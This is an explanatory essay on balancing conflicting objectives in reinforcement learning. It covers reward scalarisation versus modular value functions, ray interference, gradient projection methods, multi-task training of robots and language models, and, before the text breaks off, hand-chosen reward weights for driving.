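# Balancing conflicting objectives in reinforcement learning: one combined reward or separate value functions

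## Two places where goals can be combined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many rounds, it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Researchers have used the method to play video games, control robots and, more recently, train language models.

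The standard theory uses one reward, but most practical tasks have several goals, and these often conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operator wants hydroelectric power and irrigation water but no floods. Storing more water for the fields raises the risk of a flood.

A designer can combine conflicting goals either in the reward or when the agent chooses an action. In the first approach, the designer adds the goals into a single number before learning starts and trains an ordinary agent on it. In the second, the agent learns a separate forecast for each goal and adds up the forecasts whenever it picks an action. The two approaches look almost interchangeable on paper, and under certain conditions they are exactly the same.

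### A robot with parcels and a battery

Suppose a robot must deliver parcels and keep its battery charged. The battery is either full or low, and at each step the robot either delivers a parcel or charges. Charging always leaves the battery full. Delivering a parcel on a full battery leaves it low. Delivering on a low battery succeeds, but the robot then breaks down and a technician recharges it, so it starts the next step with a full battery. Each delivery earns a parcel reward of 1, each breakdown earns a battery reward of −3, and all other rewards are 0.

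The battery level is the state, and delivering and charging are the actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. For example, a cautious policy delivers when the battery is full and charges when it is low, while a reckless one always delivers.

To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each one earns, counting a reward k steps away γᵏ times as much as a reward now. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value function of a policy as the expected discounted sum of rewards from a state when the agent follows that policy. Starting with a full battery, the cautious robot collects parcel rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. With γ = 0.9, their discounted sum is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.26.

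A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s now and follows the policy afterwards. If the cautious robot makes one rash delivery with a low battery and then returns to its usual policy, the Q-value for parcels is 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 5.74, compared with 4.74 for charging as usual. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. The rash delivery has an advantage of 1 for parcels and −3 for the battery.

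### How an agent learns values

The agent usually has no description of its surroundings from which to compute these numbers, so it estimates them from experience. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in state s′ and there takes action a′. The Sarsa algorithm, named after those five letters, makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket compares the old estimate with a fresher one, built from the reward that arrived and the estimate for what comes next. The step size η sets how far the old estimate moves. Q-learning changes one term. In place of Q(s′, a′), the value of the action the agent really took next, it uses the largest Q-value available in s′:

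Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The change matters because a learning agent must sometimes try actions that look poor to find out whether they are good. Sarsa's estimates take those experiments into account because it learns about the policy that generates the data, which is called on-policy learning. Q-learning is off-policy. It estimates the value of always choosing the best action, whatever the agent is actually doing, so it can learn from old recordings or from another agent's behaviour.

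With two battery levels and two actions, the Q-values fit in a table of four numbers. A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the Q-values from the state. All states share the network's parameters, so correcting one estimate changes others. If several goals share a network, an update that improves one can worsen another, which is called interference. Using a network can also make the estimates unstable. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a seven-state problem in which every reward is zero, yet the estimates grow without limit. This happens because the problem combines approximated values, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and off-policy data.

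Many modern agents keep the policy in its own network, the actor, and train a second estimator, the critic, whose values show which of the actor's actions did better than expected.

### The two designs

Number the goals 1, 2 and so on, and let Rᵢ be the reward for goal i. The combination weights wᵢ say how much each goal counts. In the first design, the designer forms a scalarised reward and the agent learns one Q from it:

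R = Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q(s, a).

This is a monolithic agent. In the second design each goal has a module, a learner with its own reward and its own value function, and an arbitrator turns their values into one action:

learn each Qᵢ from Rᵢ, and take the action with the largest Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

*Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) uses this weighted sum as the starting point for a cleaning robot that must also avoid collisions and recharge. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which all modules observe the same action and the same change of state, and only the reward differs between modules.

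There is a respectable case for combining goals into a single reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that the hypothesis allows for tasks with several goals, but implies that they can always be converted into single-goal tasks. The survey agrees that this conversion is easy, and that standard methods will solve the resulting task, when the designer knows the weights and a weighted sum expresses what people want.

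### When the designs agree

Fix one policy, and let every goal use the same discount factor. Write rᵢ(k) for the reward that goal i receives k steps from now, and E for the average over everything random. The Q-value of the scalarised reward under that policy is

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(k) ] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₖ γᵏ rᵢ(k) ] = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

The middle step only reorders a sum and uses the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. So for a fixed policy, weighting the rewards gives the same result as weighting the values. Roijers and colleagues give the same derivation for state values.

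For the reckless robot, weighting the values gives the same result as weighting the rewards. Starting from a full battery, its parcel value is 10 and its battery value is −14.21, because it breaks down every second step. With equal weights of 0.5, these values combine to −2.11. Weighting the rewards first gives the stream 0.5, −1, 0.5, −1 and so on, whose discounted sum is also −2.11.

Both conditions are necessary. If the battery had a discount factor of 0.99 and the parcels 0.9, the relative importance of the two goals would change with distance into the future, and no single discount factor could reproduce that change. The policy must also be the same in every term, though it need not be a good one. Adding a parcel value computed for the reckless robot to a battery value computed for the cautious one does not give the value of any policy.

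With tables and Sarsa the agreement holds during learning as well. Multiply each module's correction by its weight and add them up:

Σᵢ wᵢ [ rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ] = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The right-hand side is the monolithic agent's correction. If both agents have the same starting values, step size and random draws, they will always take identical actions, and the two designs will differ only in how they keep track of values.

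### Where they part

Q-learning breaks the equality because the maximum of a sum is not generally the sum of the maxima. A monolithic Q-learner selects the action with the highest weighted total, while separate Q-learning modules each select their own best action. The parcel values therefore describe a robot that always delivers, and the battery values describe one that never breaks down. With equal weights and a low battery, their sum is 4.5, but the best real policy earns only 2.37. This overestimate doesn't change the robot's choice here, but in some other tasks it leads to the wrong action.

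With neural networks, the equality no longer holds even for Sarsa. A monolithic network fits one quantity with one set of parameters. Modules can each have their own network, which prevents interference between goals but means that each network must learn any common features separately. Alternatively, modules can share most of a network, which allows interference. Separate values may also be simpler functions. Roijers and colleagues note that the vector of values can be easier to estimate than the weighted total, even when the weights are known in advance.

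One reason is that a module's state can leave out anything irrelevant to its goal. Simpkins and Isbell use a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a five-by-five grid. A table covering the positions of all three needs 25³ = 15,625 states, while separate food and wolf modules need 625 each. The smaller tables lose some information, because where the rabbit goes depends on the wolf, and a food module without the wolf's position can only average over that effect.

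The learners also receive different data. When Tajmajer's cleaning robot hits a wall under a merged reward, it gets a negative number that looks just like the one for a flat battery. With a separate reward for each goal, only the collision module gets the penalty. The parcel robot has the same problem in a milder form. A delivery that ends in a breakdown yields −1 under equal weights, and the robot can't tell from that number that a parcel arrived. A monolithic agent can still learn the right total, given enough experience, but it can't recover the parts afterwards.

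Where the goals are combined matters most when somebody wants to change the weights. The weights are built into everything a monolithic agent has learned, so changing them requires more training, while an arbitrator can use new weights at the next step. Tajmajer wanted the owner of a cleaning robot to be able to trade carefulness against cleanliness after training. By the identity above, re-weighted Sarsa values are correct for the policy the agent used to follow. A standard theorem guarantees that choosing the best action by these values does no worse than that policy under the new weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is close to the best possible policy.

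### The Pareto front

Even without weights, we can rule out some policies. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes achieved by policies that no other policy dominates. At any point on the front, no goal can improve unless another gets worse. Here are the robot's options when it starts with a full battery, counting only policies that always take the same action in the same state.

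| Policy | Parcel value | Battery value | Total, parcels 0.5 and battery 0.5 | Total, parcels 0.8 and battery 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.26 | 0 | 2.63 | 4.21 |
| Reckless | 10 | −14.21 | −2.11 | 5.16 |
| Always charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious policy dominates permanent charging. Neither the cautious nor the rash policy dominates the other, so both are on the front, and the weights decide between them. The rash policy is preferred when the battery's share of the weight falls below a quarter, because a rash delivery gains one parcel but causes a breakdown with a penalty of three. Lowering the battery's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 therefore leaves the choice unchanged, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 switches the choice from cautious to rash. For this robot, some choice of weights selects each point on the front, but this is not true of every task.

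### From modular learning to multi-objective surveys

Work on agents made of several learners goes back to the early 1990s, when Singh, in *The Efficient Learning of Multiple Task Sequences*, built a modular network that learned simple tasks and longer tasks made of the simple ones in sequence. Jonas Karlsson's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Solve Multiple Goals*, appeared in 1997. In 2003, Russell and Zimdars, and separately Sprague and Ballard, proposed modules that learn with Sarsa and an arbitrator that adds their Q-values. Simpkins and Isbell treat the two methods as equivalent.

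In 2000, Shelton argued in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* that merging rewards can discard information the agent needs. His example is a home entertainment system that picks programmes for whoever is in the room and earns one point per person watching. A reward of 2 does not show which two people are watching. The system could eventually work that out, but the designer knew it from the start and discarded it. Also, if residents give the rewards themselves, someone who gives numbers twice as large gets twice the influence.

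One of Shelton's experiments uses a track with two loops that meet at a junction. One source rewards each trip round the left loop, and the other rewards each trip round the right. An agent trained on the summed reward has no reason to leave whichever loop it settles on, so it may earn nothing from one source. Shelton's method gave each source a limited number of votes over the agent's actions and searched for a balance in which no source could gain by voting differently. The resulting agent picked a loop at random at the junction and then went round it quickly. When one source was removed, the agent adapted without further learning.

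The improvement came from a different arbitrator, which limits how far any source can override the rest. This arbitrator needed separate information about each source, but keeping separate values would not have been enough by itself. Adding the two sources' values would have failed just as the summed reward did, because for any one policy the sum of the values equals the value of the summed reward. Averaging the policies that are best for each source would not have helped either, since by Shelton's account that agent would dither near the junction.

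The survey by Roijers and colleagues organised this scattered literature by what is known about the weights and when it is known. Hayes and colleagues turned the same question into practical advice. They bluntly criticised the habit of adjusting one reward until the agent behaves acceptably, because the designer tries only a handful of reward functions and may stop far from the best available behaviour. They cite work on a mechanical clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. A single reward gave acceptable results, but a later study that tried several ways of weighing the two aims found better results.

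Their other objections concern people more than algorithms. An engineer who sets the reward may be making trade-offs that should be left to a government. People change their minds, and a single-reward agent then needs retraining. Such an agent also cannot explain its decisions. If a robot breaks a vase, a single value shows only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. Separate values could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. Finally, some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. Separate values help with explanation and changes of mind, but someone still has to choose the weights, and an arbitrator that only adds the values up is still limited to preferences that a weighted sum can express.

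## A two-goal bandit that learns one goal at a time

The parcel robot example is so small that its values can be calculated directly from a formula, so they didn't depend on how the learning went. In a shared network, how the learning goes matters a great deal. Even with the right reward and weights that everybody accepts, an agent can improve on one goal for much of its training while getting worse on the other. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found this behaviour in a problem with only three parameters, small enough for them to write down the learning dynamics exactly. The name comes from their plot of the learning paths, which looks a little like a ray, the fish.

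### Three parameters, two goals

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem in which actions have no later consequences. In each round, the agent sees a context (the situation it is in), picks an action and receives a reward. This bandit has two equally likely contexts and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in context 2, and the wrong action earns nothing. The two goals are J₁, the probability that the agent acts correctly in context 1, and J₂, the same probability for context 2. The agent trains on their sum.

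Unlike parcels and battery charge, these goals are compatible, because one policy can choose the right action in both contexts. The Pareto front is the single point (1, 1), which is optimal for any positive weights, so any failure must come from the learning.

The policy is

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter θ₁ has an effect only in context 1, and θ₂ only in context 2. The parameter θ₃ is a bias towards action 1 in both contexts, so raising it helps the first goal and hurts the second. θ₃ represents the shared layers of a neural network.

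The agent learns with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely whenever it earns a reward, so an agent that is rarely right in a context rarely learns anything in it. In context 1, the agent picks the right action with probability J₁, so its average update there is J₁ times the gradient of log J₁, which equals the gradient of J₁.

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), which gives the two gradients, with the parameters in the order θ₁, θ₂, θ₃:

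∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) · (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) · (0, 1, −1)

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between such gradients. A cosine of 1 means a small step for one goal is also the best small step for the other. A cosine of 0 means the step leaves performance on the other goal unchanged, and a negative cosine means it worsens it. Here the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) have an inner product of −1 and each have length √2, so the cosine is −1/2 regardless of what the agent has learned.

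To find how fast each goal improves, take the inner product of its gradient with the full update, ∇J₁ + ∇J₂. Write a for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂). In the limit of small steps,

rate of J₁ = 2a² − ab

rate of J₂ = 2b² − ab

The squared term is a goal's progress from its own gradient, and the product ab is the damage from the other goal's.

Suppose the agent is right 10% of the time in context 1 and 30% of the time in context 2. Then a = 0.09 and b = 0.21. J₁ changes at a rate of 0.0162 − 0.0189 = −0.0027, and J₂ at 0.0882 − 0.0189 = 0.0693, so the agent gets worse at its weaker goal while improving at its stronger one. The sum still rises at a rate of about 0.067, so a designer who watches only the total reward would miss the decline in J₁.

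### Winner-take-all regions and plateaus

If we follow the equations from that point, J₁ falls to about 0.066 while J₂ rises above 0.85. J₁ starts to recover only when the second goal is nearly learned and its gradient has shrunk.

Schaul and colleagues call a region winner-take-all if one goal improves there while every other goal stalls or falls. In the bandit, J₁ falls whenever b is more than twice a. When both success rates are close to zero, this happens roughly when J₂ is more than twice J₁. If starting points near zero are spread evenly over all directions, about 59% of them lie in one of the two winner-take-all regions.

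Learning slows down at the end of the region. In the square with axes J₁ and J₂, learning stops at all four corners. The corner (1, 1) is the optimum, and a learner near (0, 0) moves away from it. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) are saddle points, which attract learning paths from some directions and repel them in others. Learning becomes very slow on a path that passes close to a saddle point, because the agent has nothing left to learn about one goal and almost never succeeds at the other.

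On the line J₂ = 1 − J₁, a and b are equal and the total rate of progress is 2J₁²(1 − J₁)². Near the saddle points, learning is slowest on this line before it speeds up again, so a lower rate there means a longer plateau. (For J₁ between about 0.37 and 0.63, there is no plateau at the crossing.) The path from our example crosses near J₁ = 0.08, where progress has dropped from a peak of about 0.098 to about 0.011, a mild slowdown. A path that crosses at J₁ = 0.01 slows to 0.0002, while a perfectly balanced learner goes through the middle of the square more than 600 times as fast.

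Very flat plateaus were common. In simulations that began with a total performance of 0.2, 20% of the on-policy runs crossed a plateau with a flatness of 10⁻⁵ or less. By the formula, the neglected goal's success rate at that point was about 0.2%. Runs that began with unequal success rates were the most likely to get stuck.

If the designer tries to fix this by giving the two rewards weights w₁ and w₂, the rate of change of J₁ becomes a(2w₁a − w₂b), so the first goal improves only if w₁/w₂ exceeds b/(2a). A ratio of 1.2 is enough at the starting point of the example, but at J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.5 it has to be almost 13. The weight needed to protect a goal thus depends on how far each goal has progressed, regardless of how much anyone cares about either one. A fixed weight large enough for the worst moment will suppress the other goal at other times.

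### Why it takes two ingredients

Schaul and colleagues removed interference and coupling (their term for the link between performance and learning) in turn, and found that neither produces the plateaus alone.

Dropping θ₃ removes the interference. The policy is then a table with one independent entry per context, and the cosine is 0. Training a separate network for each context has the same effect. The rates become a² and b², which are never negative. The saddle points remain, and a learner that starts next to one is still slow, but learning one goal no longer pushes the other towards them.

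Supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right action every time, removes the coupling while keeping θ₃. The factor of J₁ in front of the update disappears because the agent no longer has to find the right action by chance before it can learn from it. The cosine is still −1/2, but J₁ now changes at the rate J₁(1 − J₁)(1 − 2J₁ + J₂). This rate can be negative only when J₁ is well ahead of J₂, so only the leading goal can get worse. The saddle points and plateaus disappear.

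| Learner, at J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3 | Cosine | Rate of J₁ | Rate of J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, shared bias | −1/2 | −0.0027 | 0.069 |
| On-policy, no shared bias | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.044 |
| Supervised, shared bias | −1/2 | 0.099 | 0.105 |

The learners follow different objectives, so the signs in this table mean more than the sizes.

An agent can also break the coupling without a teacher by choosing actions uniformly at random during training. It then finds the right action half the time, however bad its policy is, and its average update points in the same direction as the supervised one. Even if only 10% of its actions are random, the agent still learns something about a goal on which its policy never succeeds. Off-policy learning has a reputation for instability, and Schaul and colleagues say its benefit here surprised some of them.

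The argument extends beyond this bandit. Suppose each goal's gradient is a direction multiplied by a factor f(J) that depends on current performance J. For the on-policy learner, f(J) = J(1 − J), and for the supervised one, f(J) = 1 − J. If f(0) = 0 for some goal, an agent with no success at that goal learns nothing about it. This creates a saddle point, with plateaus near it under mild smoothness assumptions. If the cosine between the goals' gradients is also negative, there are winner-take-all regions that lead to the plateaus.

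Adding more goals makes the problem worse. With eight contexts and eight actions, a typical run learned about three goals, hit a plateau, and then learned most of the rest one at a time, with a plateau before each. Each plateau took exponentially longer to cross than the one before. Schaul and colleagues offer two explanations. The last goals start from the lowest success rates because they have been suppressed the longest. Also, any step that helps a late goal may damage the goals already learned, which then dominate the next update and undo part of that step, so only changes that don't affect any of the earlier goals last.

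### Testing for it in a real agent

To diagnose ray interference when the goals are known, a designer can plot each goal separately and check whether progress on some stalls while others improve, then resumes later. Training a separate network for each goal on the same fixed data can confirm the diagnosis. When only a total score is available, the first symptom is a plateau in the learning curve of a single run. Averaging over many runs tends to hide the plateaus because they come at different times. The designer can then run two control experiments, one that changes the network's size or structure, which affects interference, and one that fixes the data or makes the learning more off-policy, which reduces the coupling. If the plateaus fade, ray interference probably caused them.

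Schaul and colleagues stress that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, even in complex tasks, and that some agents trained on many tasks at once show none. The tasks may help each other more than they interfere, or standard tricks for stabilising training may suppress the effect. The researchers derived the exact dynamics only for the small bandit, and their case that the effect matters in large agents rests mostly on analogy.

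Giving each module its own network prevents interference, and in the bandit that would be enough, because both contexts keep coming up whatever the agent does. But a robot's modules share one body, so the arbitrator's choices determine what every module observes. If the parcel module learns quickly and its values dominate the sum, the robot delivers nearly all the time and the battery module gets very little data about charging. Q-learning lets the battery module learn from any charging that does occur, but it can't supply the outcome of an action the robot never took. The coupling therefore remains, and the modules still need some source of exploration. Schaul and colleagues expect coupling to be stronger in full reinforcement learning than in their bandit, since an agent tends to spend its time where it already earns reward.

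### Projecting out the conflict

Sharing a network has real advantages, and a good deal of research tries to keep them while removing the conflict from the updates. The best-known method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. At each step it computes one gradient per task and checks every pair. If the cosine is zero or positive, it changes nothing. If the cosine is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

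g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and likewise for g₂, using the original g₁. It then adds up the results. With more than two tasks it goes through the others in random order.

In the bandit, the projected gradients are a · (1, ½, ½) and b · (½, 1, −½). Following their sum improves J₁ at a rate of 1.5a² and J₂ at 1.5b², so at our usual point J₁ improves at 0.012 instead of getting worse. These rates are 1.5 times those of the learner with no shared bias. Projection removes the winner-take-all regions but leaves the coupling unchanged, and a goal with a 1% success rate still improves at only about 0.00015.

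Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is strongly curved. A step along the dominant gradient then improves its own task less than the gradient predicts and harms the other task more. They do not claim that conflict is always harmful, since the plain sum of the gradients is the right direction for improving the total. They also prove that for two tasks with convex losses and a small enough step, the method ends either at the optimum or at a point where the cosine between the gradients is exactly −1. At such a point both projected gradients are zero and learning stops, perhaps far from the optimum. They consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy.

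The main reinforcement learning test of PCGrad used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and so on. With PCGrad, a single off-policy agent learned all ten tasks in the smaller version and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one. Without it, the shared agent learned fewer than half in each. Separate agents eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty. So on these tasks, sharing a network was useful once PCGrad controlled the conflict between gradients. A closer look at two tasks showed a pattern similar to the bandit's. While the agent had learned only one task, the gradients kept conflicting strongly, with one dominating the other. This became less frequent once the agent trained with PCGrad began to solve the second task.

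Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, later found that adding up the task losses matched or beat the specialised methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning, once the plain sum had the usual regularisation and stabilisation. They suggest that many of the specialised methods work partly as regularisers. If so, a gain from PCGrad does not show that conflict was the problem. *Recon* (2023) reports that methods of this kind reduce the number of conflicts only slightly, and sometimes increase it. PCGrad changes the current step, and the tasks may conflict just as much at the next one.

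The cosine is also a limited guide to which tasks to train together. In *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), groups of Meta-World tasks chosen by estimating how well they would train together did 35% better than groups chosen by gradient similarity. The cosine describes one very small step from the current parameters, but the benefit of training two tasks together builds up over thousands of steps. The cosine also ignores the lengths of the gradients, which in the bandit determine whether performance on a goal falls or just improves more slowly.

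### Tests on robots

Robot training now often runs a thousand or more simulations in parallel. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in this setting on 50 arm tasks and 20 obstacle courses for a four-legged robot. On-policy methods did clearly better than off-policy ones, so the remedy of learning more off-policy can do more harm than good. Conflicts between gradients mostly affected the critic rather than the policy, which is some support for separating the values even when all the tasks share one policy.

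On courses with sparse rewards, learning many tasks together did not get the agents past an early period of stagnation, but a curriculum did. Each agent began on the easiest terrain and moved on once it had covered at least 80% of the course. The curriculum changes the data so that even a poor policy earns some reward, and it does not modify the gradients. It addresses the coupling half of the problem, which gradient projection would not have solved.

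The experiments so far concern separate tasks. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to several goals within one task. A robot's reward is usually a sum of terms for the task itself, such as running speed, and terms that discourage ugly or wasteful movement, such as a penalty on motor torque. Their method keeps the sum but gives the critic one output per term, computes a separate policy gradient from each, and projects out the parts that conflict. When a task term conflicts with a movement penalty, only the penalty's gradient changes, so the penalty cannot slow progress on the task.

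On 13 simulated tasks, the average gain over the standard on-policy method was a modest 4.6%, on a scale that treats gains and losses symmetrically. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more measured conflict, with a rank correlation of 0.74, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the average gain. When the experimenters added more reward terms to a running humanoid, the standard method tended to settle on a behaviour that served only one of those terms.

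This design combines the goals in the policy's gradient, rather than in the reward or the choice of action. The critic estimates each goal's value separately. Because the finished robot has a single policy, its owner can't change the goals' weights afterwards, as they could with an arbitrator.

### Tests on language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train a single language model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, conversation and other tasks. Most of the recent studies use GRPO or a closely related method. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

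The evidence on gradient conflict in these models is mixed. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and general chat together. In the 8-billion-parameter model, where they measured the gradients, the two domains frequently conflicted. Changing the proportions did not solve the problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 90% mathematics still produced worse mathematics than training on mathematics alone. Average scores for plain mixing, PCGrad on the whole network, and PCGrad applied separately within each block of the network were 25.9, 30.1 and 30.2 for one model and 40.4, 44.2 and 44.9 for the other. Most of the improvement came from using PCGrad, and applying it block by block added little. With instruction following as a third domain, the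 block-by-block version had a clearer lead in the larger model, 32.6 against 30.3.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, and compared the total change in its parameters after each. The cosines between these changes were around 10⁻⁵, effectively zero, with reinforcement learning, and at least 0.1 in size with supervised learning on example answers. When the model learned the four subjects one after another, reinforcement learning raised its logic score from 31% to 43%, while supervised learning cut it to 9%. Part of their explanation is that the advantages in a group add up to zero, which cancels whatever the gradients of all the answers have in common.

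That doesn't necessarily contradict the bandit, where supervised learning was the safe option, because the bandit learns both goals at once. Supervised learning also caused no collapse when Zhu and colleagues mixed the four subjects. The disagreement with Cai and colleagues is harder to explain. One group compared gradients at the same moment in a mixed run, while the other compared total changes after separate runs. Small, sparse changes among millions of parameters are likely to be nearly perpendicular anyway, so a cosine of 10⁻⁵ is weaker evidence than the test scores that the subjects are compatible. The choice of tasks probably matters too, since all four subjects have answers a program can check. When Cai and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on chat and then on mathematics, its chat score ended at −0.1, compared with 31.0 in the reverse order.

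Differences in gradient size are a separate problem. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others and so dominate the shared update. Weighting the rewards equally therefore does not give each task equal influence on the model. The model did not reliably improve more on the tasks with larger gradients, and on some of them it improved much less.

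The coupling between success rate and learning is easier to see in GRPO. A bandit agent with a low success rate learned slowly, but a GRPO model learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong, because every advantage is then zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked the consequences during training on mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 steps the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell below its starting level and kept falling. As training went on, updates on some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers to others, mostly those where correct answers had been unlikely from the start. Training only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, with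 a penalty for forgetting its earlier answers, reversed much of the decline in the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 67% of problems within 256 attempts before training, 61% after ordinary training and 72% with their method. Single-attempt accuracy was about 30% with both methods.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested ray interference most directly, in *POPE*. They collected 256 hard problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts at each, and trained the model on these alone or together with easier ones. As a remedy, they also tried showing it the opening of a human-written solution in half of the hard training examples. The table gives success rates in per cent, measured without such hints. AIME is a mathematics competition.

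| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| 256 hard with partial solutions, and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

The easy problems raised the competition score but greatly lowered the score on the hard set, so a developer who checked only the competition would have missed the damage. Some of it may be due to dilution, since the hard problems were only a fifth of the larger mixture. The success rate over 16 attempts also didn't get worse between the second row and the third. But a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem suggests that interference contributed too. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly alongside an unrelated easy problem than when it trained on the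 hard problem alone, while a closely related problem that was just as easy slowed it far less. Similarly, when a single answer earns two rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for brevity, the model satisfies the easier one first.

The partial solutions restored performance on the hard set to its level when training included no easy problems, without changing the weights or projecting gradients. They addressed the coupling by ensuring that some attempts at a hard problem earned a reward. This only works if someone has already solved the problem.

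## Reward weights chosen by hand in driving, robotics and user studies

The designer of a self-driving car has to choose reward weights, unlike in the bandit, where one policy could satisfy both goals completely. Progress, collisions, fuel, comfort and traffic law all come in different units, so the designer must decide, for example, how many metres of progress are worth one collision. Most designers guess the weights, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the weights.

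### Driving rewards and the crashes they permit

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. These included every such paper they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus several from specialist driving venues. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

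They also developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four in the table is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Example or finding in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 papers, for example a penalty for changing lanes |
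| Preference order | A plainly worse trip that earns more | 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed the calculation |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same | All 9 far too lenient for real roads |
| Loopholes | Bad habits that the reward encourages | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Something people want that earns nothing | Passenger comfort |
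| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the agent performs well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The checks on preference order and risk tolerance use three imaginary trips, in which a car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the successful trip first and the crash last, but under seven of the nine rewards the crash earned more than staying parked. In the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 and a collision with maximum damage subtracts 0.00002, which 0.02 millimetres of progress would offset. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes earns about 501, while a parked car earns 0. The agent still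 has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the trip and loses the reward for the remaining distance, but it has no reason to stay parked when it can't drive safely.

The other two rewards put the trips in the right order, so the remaining question is how much risk they allow. Suppose a car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Write S, C and I for the total rewards of the successful, crashed and idle trips. Driving and parking earn the same on average when pS + (1 − p)C = I, which rearranges to

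p / (1 − p) = (I − C) / (S − I)

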